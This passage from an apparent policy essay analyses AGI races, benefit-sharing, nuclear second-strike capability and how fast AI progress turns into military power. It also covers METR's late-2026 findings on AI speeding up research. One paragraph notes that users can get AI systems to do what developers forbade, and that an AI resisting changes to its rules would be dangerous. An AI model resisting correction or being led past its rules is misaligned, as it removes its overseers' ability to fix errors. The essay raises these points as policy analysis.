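| Follower's share | AGI value at which states deploy | AGI value at which deploying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 128 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 170 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.495 | 200 | 202 |

The gap between the two values in each row is Tan's "suicide region". It closes when S is 50/101, or about 0.495, where both values are 202. Tan gets the same share from the formula

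S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

although Tan derives it by asking when states would wait as long as a planner who counted the disaster's cost to both of them.

A promise of 40 percent would be very generous, but in this model it only raises the trigger from 2 to 10, because almost any advantage to leading is worth racing for when the rival will deploy anyway. The necessary share grows with the size of the disaster. A quarter would close the gap if D were 1, and the share approaches one half for very large disasters.

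Tan does not model the possibility that the winner refuses to pay, and the result is very sensitive to it. If states think there is a 10 percent chance that the winner will keep everything, a promised share of 0.495 is worth only about 0.446 to them, and the trigger falls from about 200 to 18. If they think the chance of payment is only 50 percent, the trigger falls to 4. Real governments may have other reasons to hold back, so the exact numbers matter less than how steeply the trigger falls.

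### Proposals for sharing the benefits

The best-known early proposal dealt with companies. In 2020 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the Windfall Clause, under which AI firms would bind themselves to donate a meaningful part of their profits if those profits ever exceeded any in history. Dennis and colleagues explain that firms would commit before they had large profits, and that the threshold could be a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output.

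OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a nonprofit. By early 2025 the company was reportedly planning to drop this model to attract investors, long before there was any windfall to share. The Windfall Clause also relies on courts that can make a company pay, but if the winner is a state, no court has that power over it.

Later proposals involve governments more directly. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the inputs to AI development, such as chips and data, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the proceeds. They report that China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its principles, and that the United States has led a $100 million partnership for AI access and training in developing countries. These programs are much smaller than the shares in Tan's model and are not meant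 for a rival that might retaliate.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses combining rewards with pressure. Sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI development, and certified members would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both joined, other states would have a strong incentive to follow.

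*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes sharing through ownership. Companies would develop AGI under government rules, with shareholders worldwide and safeguards against expropriation. A LessWrong post, *open global investment comparisons and critique*, explains that foreign governments could invest too. Shares have an advantage over promised aid because a rival's shares would rise in value as the company succeeded, without anyone having to decide later to be generous. The rival would also lose money if it punished the winner.

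Bostrom considers the scheme robust because it uses property rights, which are well tested, though less so between hostile governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. A winner could likewise freeze a rival's shares.

More recent work argues for sharing AI's benefits but does not solve this problem. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) finds that AI governance still lacks systematic ways to share them. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but leaves open how to achieve this in practice.

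### What would bind the winner

The winner has a selfish reason to keep paying only while its rivals can still punish it. Suppose a state would gain 5 by punishing the winner now, and the winner offers it 1 a year for ten years instead. If the state's weapons will be useless in two years, it can count on receiving only 2, so it should refuse. It would want the whole payment immediately or a guarantee that the payments will continue.

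Patell and Guest study the similar problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Gestures of goodwill prove little, even when they require large sacrifices, because an aggressive government would make them too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, since it plans to exploit its advantage later. New leaders might break even a sincere promise, and so might the leaders who made it, if having so much power changed them.

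Delaney suggests a rule against American AI models helping to overthrow foreign governments. This rule might hold better, because the models would also block attempts to build a new AI that lacked it. In principle, this could work even if no foreign state could punish the winner, because the winner's power would depend on systems that refused to break its promise. A similar rule might protect promised payments.

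Patell and Guest identify several obstacles. Users can already get AI systems to do things that their developers have forbidden. Rivals would have to check the known systems and confirm that there were no secret ones. An AI that only did research could still invent weapons that worked without its help. And an AI that resisted any change to its rules would be dangerous if the rules turned out to be wrong. This last obstacle may be the hardest to overcome, because the winner would have to give up some of its ability to correct its AI to reassure its rivals.

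If states shared control of AGI before any of them won, they would not have to trust a winner afterwards. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that several governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly on AGI, in law or in practice, and would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. But if all the data centres were in one country, its government could send in soldiers, and seats on a board would not protect the other members. Those members would need physical control over something the project could not run without.

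Early transfers could serve as a guarantee that the United States will keep its promises. Patell and Guest consider having the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country where it has little influence. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Money would be a weaker guarantee, since a sum that is enormous today might be trivial after AI had transformed the economy. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts as possible collateral, because AI would not make them more abundant.

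A winner might take its collateral back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the betrayed rival at the same time, or the host could destroy the chips first. The collateral would also restrain the winner only if the winner valued it more than dominance. Tan, who proposes that AI developers post collateral against unsafe deployment, accepts that a leader might rationally forfeit it to gain total dominance. Chips look most promising as collateral while they are scarce and the winner still needs them, but they would stop restraining it once it could quickly build replacements. Putting enough chips abroad to restrain the leader might also prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage.

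Domestic law has the advantage that a government's own courts, legislature and voters may still be able to punish it when no foreign state can. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could demand a say before any first strike. But the existing rules leave large gaps. American governments argued that air strikes in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 did not legally count as hostilities or war. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

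A law promising money to foreigners would be even weaker. Congress could repeal it, just as it relaxed the sanctions on India and Pakistan when farmers complained. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

None of these measures would reassure a rival that was sure the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and meant to use it. Patell and Guest think several of them together might reassure a rival that was unsure on either point. If the rival also expected to catch up eventually, the promise would need to last only until then. This seems right for preventing a desperate attack, but it is less encouraging for Tan's race, in which a small doubt about payment is enough to restart the competition.

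### Whether a rich winner would share anyway

The winner might share voluntarily because it could afford to. If its economy grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of its income would equal everything it produces today. Giving that much away could transform poor countries and still leave the winner 99 times as rich as before. Patell and Guest also think that a leading state might prefer outgrowing its rivals to ruling them as a tyrant, though they doubt this preference alone would make a promise credible.

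History suggests that being able to share something cheaply is not enough to make its owner share it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. Sharing the design could have saved many mothers and babies, but the family kept it secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1959 a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Volvo could still make money selling cars, whereas the Chamberlens would have lost their advantage over competitors. A winner might likewise share a cancer drug but keep the AI that designed it secret.

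Foreign aid is another reason to doubt that a state with a decisive advantage would be generous. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income. The United States was much more generous to Western Europe under the Marshall Plan after 1948, but it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence there. A state with a decisive advantage would have no such competitor.

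Rival governments may also want the ability to refuse the winner's later demands, which money cannot replace. Cheap medicine would help their people, but to refuse they would need weapons or AI of their own. A winner that gave them enough of either would lose its decisive advantage.

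## How weaker states could still retaliate

Governments that rejected the winner's offers would have to rely on whatever harm they could still do. Suppose the winner could destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons and far outproduce it, but could not be sure of stopping every attack. The rival might still have some nuclear weapons and unusual ways to deliver them, hackers and saboteurs, and a population that could fight an occupying force or refuse to work for it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most governments would have only sabotage, resistance and refusal.

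### Surviving weapons and sabotage

A small part of a large arsenal can do enormous damage. A Soviet document cited in Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) suggests that planners expected only about 15 percent of their mobile missile launchers to survive an American attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Fearon argues in his chapter for Perry World House that a state can answer coercion by using its nuclear weapons piecemeal. The weapons it keeps back still threaten its rival's cities, which gives the rival a reason not to destroy it in reply. Retaliation then has a purpose other than revenge. But this suits a state with several hidden submarines better than a state with one, because a submarine that fires a missile gives away its position.

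If missiles could not get through, a state might hide nuclear weapons under the sea or in distant orbits, which Fearon thinks a technologically sophisticated country could do. It would have to put them in place before the winner's surveillance could find them. Weapons so far from their owner could also malfunction, or a rival could discover them, and either event might start the war they were meant to prevent.

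Goldstein and Salib describe a more desperate threat, in which a state promises to detonate a large nuclear stockpile on its own territory and disrupt the world's climate. Missile defences would be irrelevant because the weapons would never be launched. But the explosions would kill the state's own people and many in neutral countries, so the threat would be hard to believe unless the government making it already expected to be destroyed.

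Sabotage is cheaper, and threats of it are easier to believe. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack strategic bombers at their airfields. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst who said a $500 drone had destroyed a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars. A winner's data centres, power lines and chip factories would be similarly expensive and hard to hide. But the Ukrainian operation worked because Russia failed to notice it, and a winner would probably watch its territory much more closely.

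Pimpale argues in AI Frontiers that sabotaging a rival's AI projects works only if it starts early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained the systems it needs. Later sabotage could still hurt the leader, but it probably would not undo its advantage.

Cyberattack is probably the least promising option, because the winner's lead would be largest in software. Fearon expects any great leap in the ability to break into networks to bring a similar leap in the ability to find intruders. If only the winner had made that leap, the loser's hackers would face a much better defender than any they had met before.

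### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Surviving weapons are of little use if everyone with the authority to fire them is dead or out of contact. Britain prepares for this with "letters of last resort". Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captains of the country's missile submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. If an attack destroys the government and its communications, the captain at sea opens the letter and follows its instructions. Gower (2019), who commanded two submarines and later oversaw policy on nuclear command at the Ministry of Defence, describes this system in *United Kingdom*.

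Only the prime minister knows what instructions are in the letters to submarine captains. Gower argues that an enemy therefore can't rule out retaliation, whatever the prime minister has written. This secrecy also lets a prime minister who considers retaliation pointless tell the captain not to fire without weakening deterrence. An enemy that realizes this might put the chance of retaliation well below certainty. It can't learn from old letters either, because the government does not keep them once a new prime minister has replaced them, according to tompashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*. Press reports say the options include retaliating, sailing to Australia, joining the American command if it still exists, and letting the captain decide.

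The main accident risk is that a captain wrongly concludes that Britain has been destroyed. Gower says the captain must first complete a long, exhaustive series of checks. A hidden submarine has time for these because nothing forces it to fire quickly. But it must also carry everything it needs for a launch, and its missiles have no physical or electronic locks that only London can open. Preventing an unauthorised launch therefore depends largely on the crew.

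The Soviet Union worried about the same kind of attack and built Perimeter, a system of rockets that could transmit launch orders to missile silos if other communications failed. Podvig explains the procedure around it:

1. During a suspected attack, the leaders send a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order and gives a reserve command post conditional authority to issue one.
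2. The reserve post waits for confirmation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for evidence that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post.
3. If both conditions hold, somebody at the post assesses the situation and decides whether to order a launch.
4. Perimeter's rockets can then send the order directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

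Podvig disputes the common description of Perimeter as a "dead hand" that would retaliate automatically, a description Winter-Levy also gave to 80,000 Hours. Podvig says the Soviet command system never operated in this mode. Fully automatic retaliation was proposed, but the idea never won enough support. In a 1985 memo quoted in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to the proposal. He added that the Soviet Union should notify its adversary when it turned the system on.

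Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after the country's leaders had been killed, may have made a launch in response to a false alarm less likely. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to launch as soon as radar shows incoming missiles. Barrett's RAND report *False Alarms, True Dangers?* suggests that reassuring Soviet generals that they could still retaliate may have been the system's most important purpose.

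But Perimeter also created a new way to start a war by mistake. In one of Barrett's scenarios, terrorists explode a nuclear bomb near Moscow during a crisis with the United States. The official in the reserve bunker feels the blast, sees that the links to headquarters are dead, and has to decide without any other information whether to fire at the United States. A meteorite could also resemble a nuclear explosion. Barrett warns that operators might mistake a cyberattack on their communications for part of a nuclear attack. A state leading in AI that tried to cut off a rival's commanders could therefore help cause the retaliation it wanted to prevent.

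A fully automatic system would go further by retaliating even if the survivors no longer saw any point in it. Goldstein and Salib think more states might build such systems if AI threatened their arsenals, perhaps with missiles that launch unless they receive a coded message at regular intervals. A communications failure could then start a nuclear war. Suppose the system needs one message a day and has a one-in-a-million chance each day of wrongly registering it as missing. The chance of an accidental war over fifty years would be almost 2 percent from this cause alone.

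All these arrangements protect the order to fire, but not the weapons. If the winner sinks the submarine, the letter sinks with it.

### North Korea's resistance to pressure

The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, according to Winter-Levy. Yet they have been unable to make North Korea give up what it cares about most, including its nuclear weapons. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that a revised constitution, which North Korea published online in November 2026, strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the weapons. If a thousandfold advantage in wealth is not enough to coerce a nuclear-armed state, a country with a decisive AI advantage might have the same difficulty even if its economy grew a hundredfold.

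Nuclear weapons only partly explain North Korea's survival, however. The country lasted 53 years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test. Throughout that time it had artillery within range of Seoul, and for most of it a formal alliance with China. Fearon acknowledges that Seoul would be dangerously exposed even to a conventional bombardment. The case shows that a poor state can resist coercion if it can badly hurt something its opponents value, whether with nuclear weapons or by other means.

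The United States and its allies also had much less to gain from overthrowing Kim than a state would have from winning a race for superintelligence. Overthrowing him would have removed a threat to them, but it would not have given them lasting control over every other rival. They therefore had less reason to accept losses than the winner of such a race might have. An AI leader might also find it easier to destroy artillery and a small nuclear force like North Korea's before either could do much damage.

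### Vietnam and Afghanistan

Winter-Levy uses the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to argue that technological superiority does not easily turn into political control. In early 1969 the United States had about 540,000 troops in South Vietnam, and it dropped more bombs on Indochina than it had in the Second World War. North Vietnam captured Saigon in 1975, two years after the last American combat troops left. In Afghanistan, American-led forces drove the Taliban from power within about two months of the first air strikes in October 2001, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

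The United States could destroy almost anything it could find in Vietnam or Afghanistan, but its opponents could hide among civilians who would not or dared not inform on them. The Soviet Union and China also supplied North Vietnam, and the Taliban sheltered in Pakistan. Losing never threatened the survival of the United States, and its voters eventually saw no reason to keep paying for the wars.

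Automation could remove much of the resisters' advantage. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants as a common minimum. By that rule, occupying China would take 28 million people, more than any country could send. A winner might build machines to do most of the work, and it would not have to justify losing them to bereaved families. Cameras and software could replace many informants. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, but Fearon cites a warning from Forethought that one leader could control armies of robots and drones that obey nobody else.

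Automated industry would also make refusing to work a less effective form of retaliation. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr region to collect coal that Germany owed as reparations. Miners and railway workers stopped work, and the German government printed money to support them. The strike made the occupation much less profitable, but printing the money helped destroy Germany's currency, and the government called off the resistance in September. The strike was partly effective because France needed miners, but a state with a decisive AI advantage could run the mines with robots.

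Outside help might disappear too. If the winner had intimidated or paid off every neighbouring government, resisters would have nowhere to shelter and nobody to supply them.

These changes make Vietnam and Afghanistan much weaker evidence than Winter-Levy's brief mention suggests, but they still have some value. The winner would first have to build the machines, which would take years, and the resisters might have cheap drones and AI of their own. Even very good surveillance might not reveal which officials were secretly working against the occupation. A winner that wanted a loyal and productive population could still fail for some of the reasons the United States did.

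But a winner might want only to stop a defeated rival from building advanced AI, rather than to govern the country. It could do this by watching the country from above and bombing any large data centre. It would need almost no cooperation from the people who lived there, so their refusal would hardly matter.

### Small demands

A winner could also avoid provoking retaliation by demanding only a little at a time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this "salami-slicing". The winner might first build an overwhelming advantage in conventional weapons and then insist on a single concession, such as Chinese acceptance of Taiwan's independence. Or it could weaken a rival's industry through plausibly deniable attacks. No single step would justify a nuclear war, but enough of them would leave the rival with little to defend.

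A weaker state might decline without being attacked. The essay's example is the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991 although it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and nobody had defeated it in war. American economic strength contributed by making the arms race so expensive. The essay bases its forecast of Russia's slow decline partly on this example. It also suggests that smaller nuclear powers could become vassals, and notes that China already has influence over North Korea through its exports of food and coal.

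North Korea is also a reason to doubt this forecast. Its economy fell far behind South Korea's, and it suffered a terrible famine in the 1990s, but the Kim family stayed in power. China opposed its nuclear tests but could not prevent them. Decline can bring down a nuclear-armed government, but it may take decades, and some governments can survive a great deal of decline.

Small demands are risky mainly because nobody knows in advance which one will provoke retaliation. The essay points out that the decision to escalate can depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour. Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938, and occupied Prague in March 1939 without a war against Britain or France. Hitler seems to have expected them to give way again over Poland, but they declared war.

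States can try to reduce the uncertainty by announcing what they will not tolerate, but such announcements are a poor guide. Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it did not respond that way when Ukraine attacked its bombers. Алешин's *Ким Чен Ын приравнял посягательство на ядерный статус КНДР к объявлению войны* (2026), on the Russian news site Vesti, reports that Kim said in November 2026 he would regard any attempt to deny North Korea's nuclear status as an open declaration of war, though other governments have refused to accept that status for twenty years. A state may also have limits it has never announced. In another of Barrett's scenarios, NATO bombs Russian command posts to help its troops in a regional war, and Moscow takes this as an attempt to take away its nuclear options.

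Splitting demands into smaller ones may not reduce the winner's total risk of provoking nuclear retaliation. If a winner makes twenty demands and each has an independent 5 percent chance of provoking retaliation, the chance that at least one does so is about 64 percent. If it splits each demand into two that each carry half the risk, it makes forty demands at 2.5 percent each, and the total risk is still about 64 percent. The tactic helps only if halving a demand reduces its risk by more than half, or if the winner can tell from its rival's reactions when to stop.

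AI might help the winner tell whether a weaker state would retaliate. The essay suggests that this would require AI able to predict or manipulate foreign leaders, and that leaders with their own AI advisers would be harder to manipulate. Fearon doubts that any AI could predict whether a particular war would turn nuclear, because the outcome depends on too many details that nobody can observe. That seems right for a sudden crisis, but it is less reassuring about a slow series of demands, since the winner could learn from each response and wait years before making the next demand.

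A rival that expected many more demands would have a reason to resist early, while its weapons still worked. It would weigh nuclear war against the eventual loss of its independence, which is much worse than the first concession. But refusing a minor demand would risk catastrophe immediately to avoid a loss that might never come. Many governments would probably give in and hope that the demands stopped.

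### What the remaining power protects

A nuclear power that kept some ability to retaliate could probably protect its territory and its government, because a state's threat to risk its own destruction is most believable when its survival is already in danger. It would have much less influence over anything else. North Korea's arsenal helps keep Kim in power, but it has not driven American troops out of South Korea or ended sanctions.

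Goldstein and Salib expect the same limit to apply after an AI breakthrough. Nuclear powers have generally fought proxy wars, backing opposing sides in another country, without using nuclear weapons. A state with AGI might start many more such wars and win them, provided it did not invade another nuclear power. It could also dominate world trade and take most of the resources in the oceans and space. States without nuclear weapons would be in the worst position, since a surviving nuclear power might not risk its own cities to save them.

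These surviving arsenals matter to a government considering a bid for superintelligence mainly because they change what it could win or lose. It could not expect to rule the other nuclear powers, so winning would be worth less. If it had a secure arsenal of its own, losing would also do it less harm, so holding back would be safer. In the earlier illustrative model, deterring a government that faced even odds whether or not it made a bid took a threat of 83. If surviving arsenals reduced the value of winning from 100 to 70 and the harm of losing from 100 to 50, a threat of 53 would be enough. The required threat would fall much less for a government that mainly wanted control of everything outside its rivals' borders.

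## Whether gradual progress keeps the threat credible

Nuclear powers could most easily keep their ability to retaliate if AI advanced slowly enough for them to respond to each new capability. On this view, a state could gain a decisive advantage only through many smaller advances, such as better software for sorting satellite images, then better sonar, then cheaper interceptors. Its rivals would see many of these coming. They could steal or copy some of the technology and build more decoys and missile trucks to offset the rest. They could also punish each advance while the leader still feared their weapons and needed their markets. If all of this worked, the leader would never become safe from punishment.

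Smaller threats are also enough to deter smaller steps. In the earlier illustrative model, it takes a threat of 110 to deter a bidder from seeking a prize of 100 if the bidder is 99 percent sure of success and rivals can probably punish it whether it wins or loses. If the bidder could win only a tenth of the prize at a time, a threat of 11 would deter each step, and ordinary sanctions might do that much harm.

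### Comparing the advance with the adaptation

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani proposed testing this argument by comparing how many months or years AI progress takes to become a usable advantage with how long the threatened states take to adapt. If the advantage arrives first, those states are vulnerable until they catch up. Winter-Levy noted that this could happen because AI advanced very fast, or because a government responded slowly to AI that advanced at an ordinary pace.

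Suppose the leader has an 18-month military lead, meaning it fields a system for finding and destroying missiles 18 months before its rival could. If the rival has no warning and needs a year to adapt, it is exposed for the first 12 months. For the last six months, it is still behind but can retaliate again.

If adaptation takes three years, the rival's missiles are exposed for the whole lead and another 18 months, because building the same system would not hide them. During those 18 months, each side could threaten the other's weapons, so each would have a reason to strike first.

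Warning shortens the exposure, since the rival can start adapting before the system works.

| Warning before the system works | Exposure if adaptation takes one year | Exposure if adaptation takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 36 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 12 months | None | 24 months |
| 18 months | None | 18 months |

Steady progress protects only states that can keep up with it. If the leader fields a new threat of this kind every 18 months, a rival that adapts in one year and always gets a year's warning is never exposed. But a rival that needs three years to adapt is permanently exposed, even with 18 months' warning each time, because the next threat arrives just as the rival finishes adapting to the last one.

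### Four speeds

People often use "AI progress" to mean four different things, which can move at very different speeds.

| Speed | What it measures | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | How fast AI gets better at tasks | Shortages of computing power or research ideas |
| Military design | How fast engineers turn better AI into weapons that work | Physical tests, missing data about the enemy |
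| Industrial production | How fast factories can make those weapons | Shortages of machines, minerals and electricity |
| Adoption by armed forces | How fast soldiers and leaders learn to use and trust them | Training, military doctrine, politics |

Suppose a new weapon takes six months of AI progress, then two years of design, three years of production and two years of adoption, for a total of seven and a half years. If AI progress became ten times faster and nothing else changed, the weapon would arrive only about five months sooner. Halving the time for the other three stages would save three and a half years. In practice the stages overlap, and better AI would speed up design too, but the example shows why a jump in model capability doesn't necessarily bring a similar jump in military power.

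Designing and producing weapons is slow today. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. How a military adopts its equipment can matter even when both sides have the same kind. In May 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But Germany had concentrated its tanks in fast-moving divisions linked by radio, and France fell in six weeks.

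Winter-Levy expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly even if the technology changes overnight, because they have to test new systems, rewrite doctrine and change how their bureaucracies work. But war can shorten the delay. Ukraine, fighting for its survival, built more than a million drones in 2024. A government that feared a rival was about to win the race to superintelligence might act with similar urgency.

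The same four speeds limit the threatened state, but usually less. It can often restore its ability to retaliate with netting, decoys or more frequent patrols, which take little design or production. Its main obstacle may be adoption, since its leaders have to accept that their existing forces are no longer safe. The Soviet navy was slow to accept this during the Cold War.

Some uses of AI skip most of these stages. Programs that break into computer networks or analyse intelligence need no factory. For these uses, model capability could turn into military advantage within months, so this is where an advance is most likely to outpace adaptation.

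### What rivals can see

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals might not notice a breakthrough in AI-assisted analysis of intelligence the leader already collects. If the leader also has enough nuclear missiles to destroy what the software finds, it doesn't have to build anything new. The rival would then be in the top row of the exposure table without warning.

New satellites and interceptors are much harder to hide. Other governments track rocket launches, interceptors need test flights, and building tens of thousands of them for a defence requires large factories. This would give a rival months or years to respond.

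Visible construction can still be hard to interpret. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used commercial satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the number and size of its cooling units. Water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that one building was running, and coloured ghosting in another image showed that fans were turning. Using the power estimate and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a wide range of 36,000 to 141,000. Satellite images also can't show what the chips are computing.

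National totals are even less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Rivals also learn about AI models from what companies choose to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of the company's models going back to 2022. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. A government that had taken over the leading project might well decide the opposite.

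A hidden advantage is less useful for coercion than for a surprise attack. If the leader proved that it could find every missile truck, the rival would know to hide them better. A rival can also protect itself by assuming that the leader's analysis is better than it looks, but then it has to spend resources on precautions that may be unnecessary.

### Could a country that is months ahead pull away?

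Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy questioned its assumption that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the world. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, they argued that dominance requires a large gap in power, which might never open. The United States had stayed ahead between 2022 and 2025, but AI had advanced at a "digestible pace" and China was only about six months behind. They thought China could very likely steal American models if it tried, which would let it stay close. Even if China fell behind, it could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to keep its second-strike capability.

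Hendrycks and Khoja replied that AI research can speed itself up. They think a lead of months could be decisive once AI does all of this research without human help, a stage they call an intelligence recursion. A reader defending *Superintelligence Strategy* in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article added that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress accelerates.

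Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader. If the pace of progress quadruples for both, the follower is still six months behind, but it now lacks improvements that would previously have taken two years. Both sides of the exchange could therefore be right about the same race, because one measures the gap in months and the other in improvements.

Whether the leader also pulls away in calendar time depends on how long the recursion takes. If it takes two years, a follower six months behind can start its own recursion when the leader is a quarter of the way through, but if it takes three months, the leader finishes before the follower starts.

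Hendrycks and Khoja's position requires a recursion fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for them to detect and sabotage it. Another critic, David Abecassis, had warned that it might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. If rivals were six months behind and needed three months to detect and sabotage the project, a recursion of three to six months would meet both conditions. A longer one would give rivals time to start their own, although the leader might still pull away if it had far more computing power.

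That makes Wildeford and Delaney's doubts more persuasive if recursive self-improvement takes years. But their argument is weaker if it happens fast, because stealing models would help China only if it could steal each new one quickly and had enough chips to run it.

### The evidence in late 2026

#### Pretraining loss

Pachocki published measurements of pretraining loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has not seen before. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The data covered 13 OpenAI models, each tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

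The improvement may be partly a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became much more capable. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

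Loss also does not reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and get rewards for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same general point for Anthropic. The capability indexes also do not show the sharp break that appears in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

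Other measures had shown an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed the speedup to models trained to reason.

Together these results are good evidence that growth in model capability can speed up within a year, but they are not direct evidence about the other three speeds. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better may be a better programmer, which could matter in cyberattacks, but nobody can tell from that how soon a country could find submarines.

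#### How much research AI is doing

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

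The 80 percent is AI's share of the acceleration, not its share of the research. Estimates of its share of the research are harder to find and depend on what counts as research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that this implies AI has more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic achieve. But more code does not always mean more useful work. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests on a popular benchmark.

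AI is weaker where research depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planning a disarming strike would require much judgment, and the planners could not check their answers beforehand.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that METR's finding may reflect the same one-time boost reaching each company at a different time, with no feedback from AI doing research. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, but it attributes most of the acceleration since then to AI.

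In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimate as a sign that recursive self-improvement is close. They calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4 percent in even their most aggressive forecast. They now expect AI to start outperforming teams of the best human researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such AI, and perhaps the model itself.

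If that forecast is right, Hendrycks and Khoja's scenario could begin before most countermeasures to it exist. But the forecast is about model capability, and a state could automate its AI research in 2027 and still need years to build the satellites and interceptors that would protect it from retaliation.

#### Computing power

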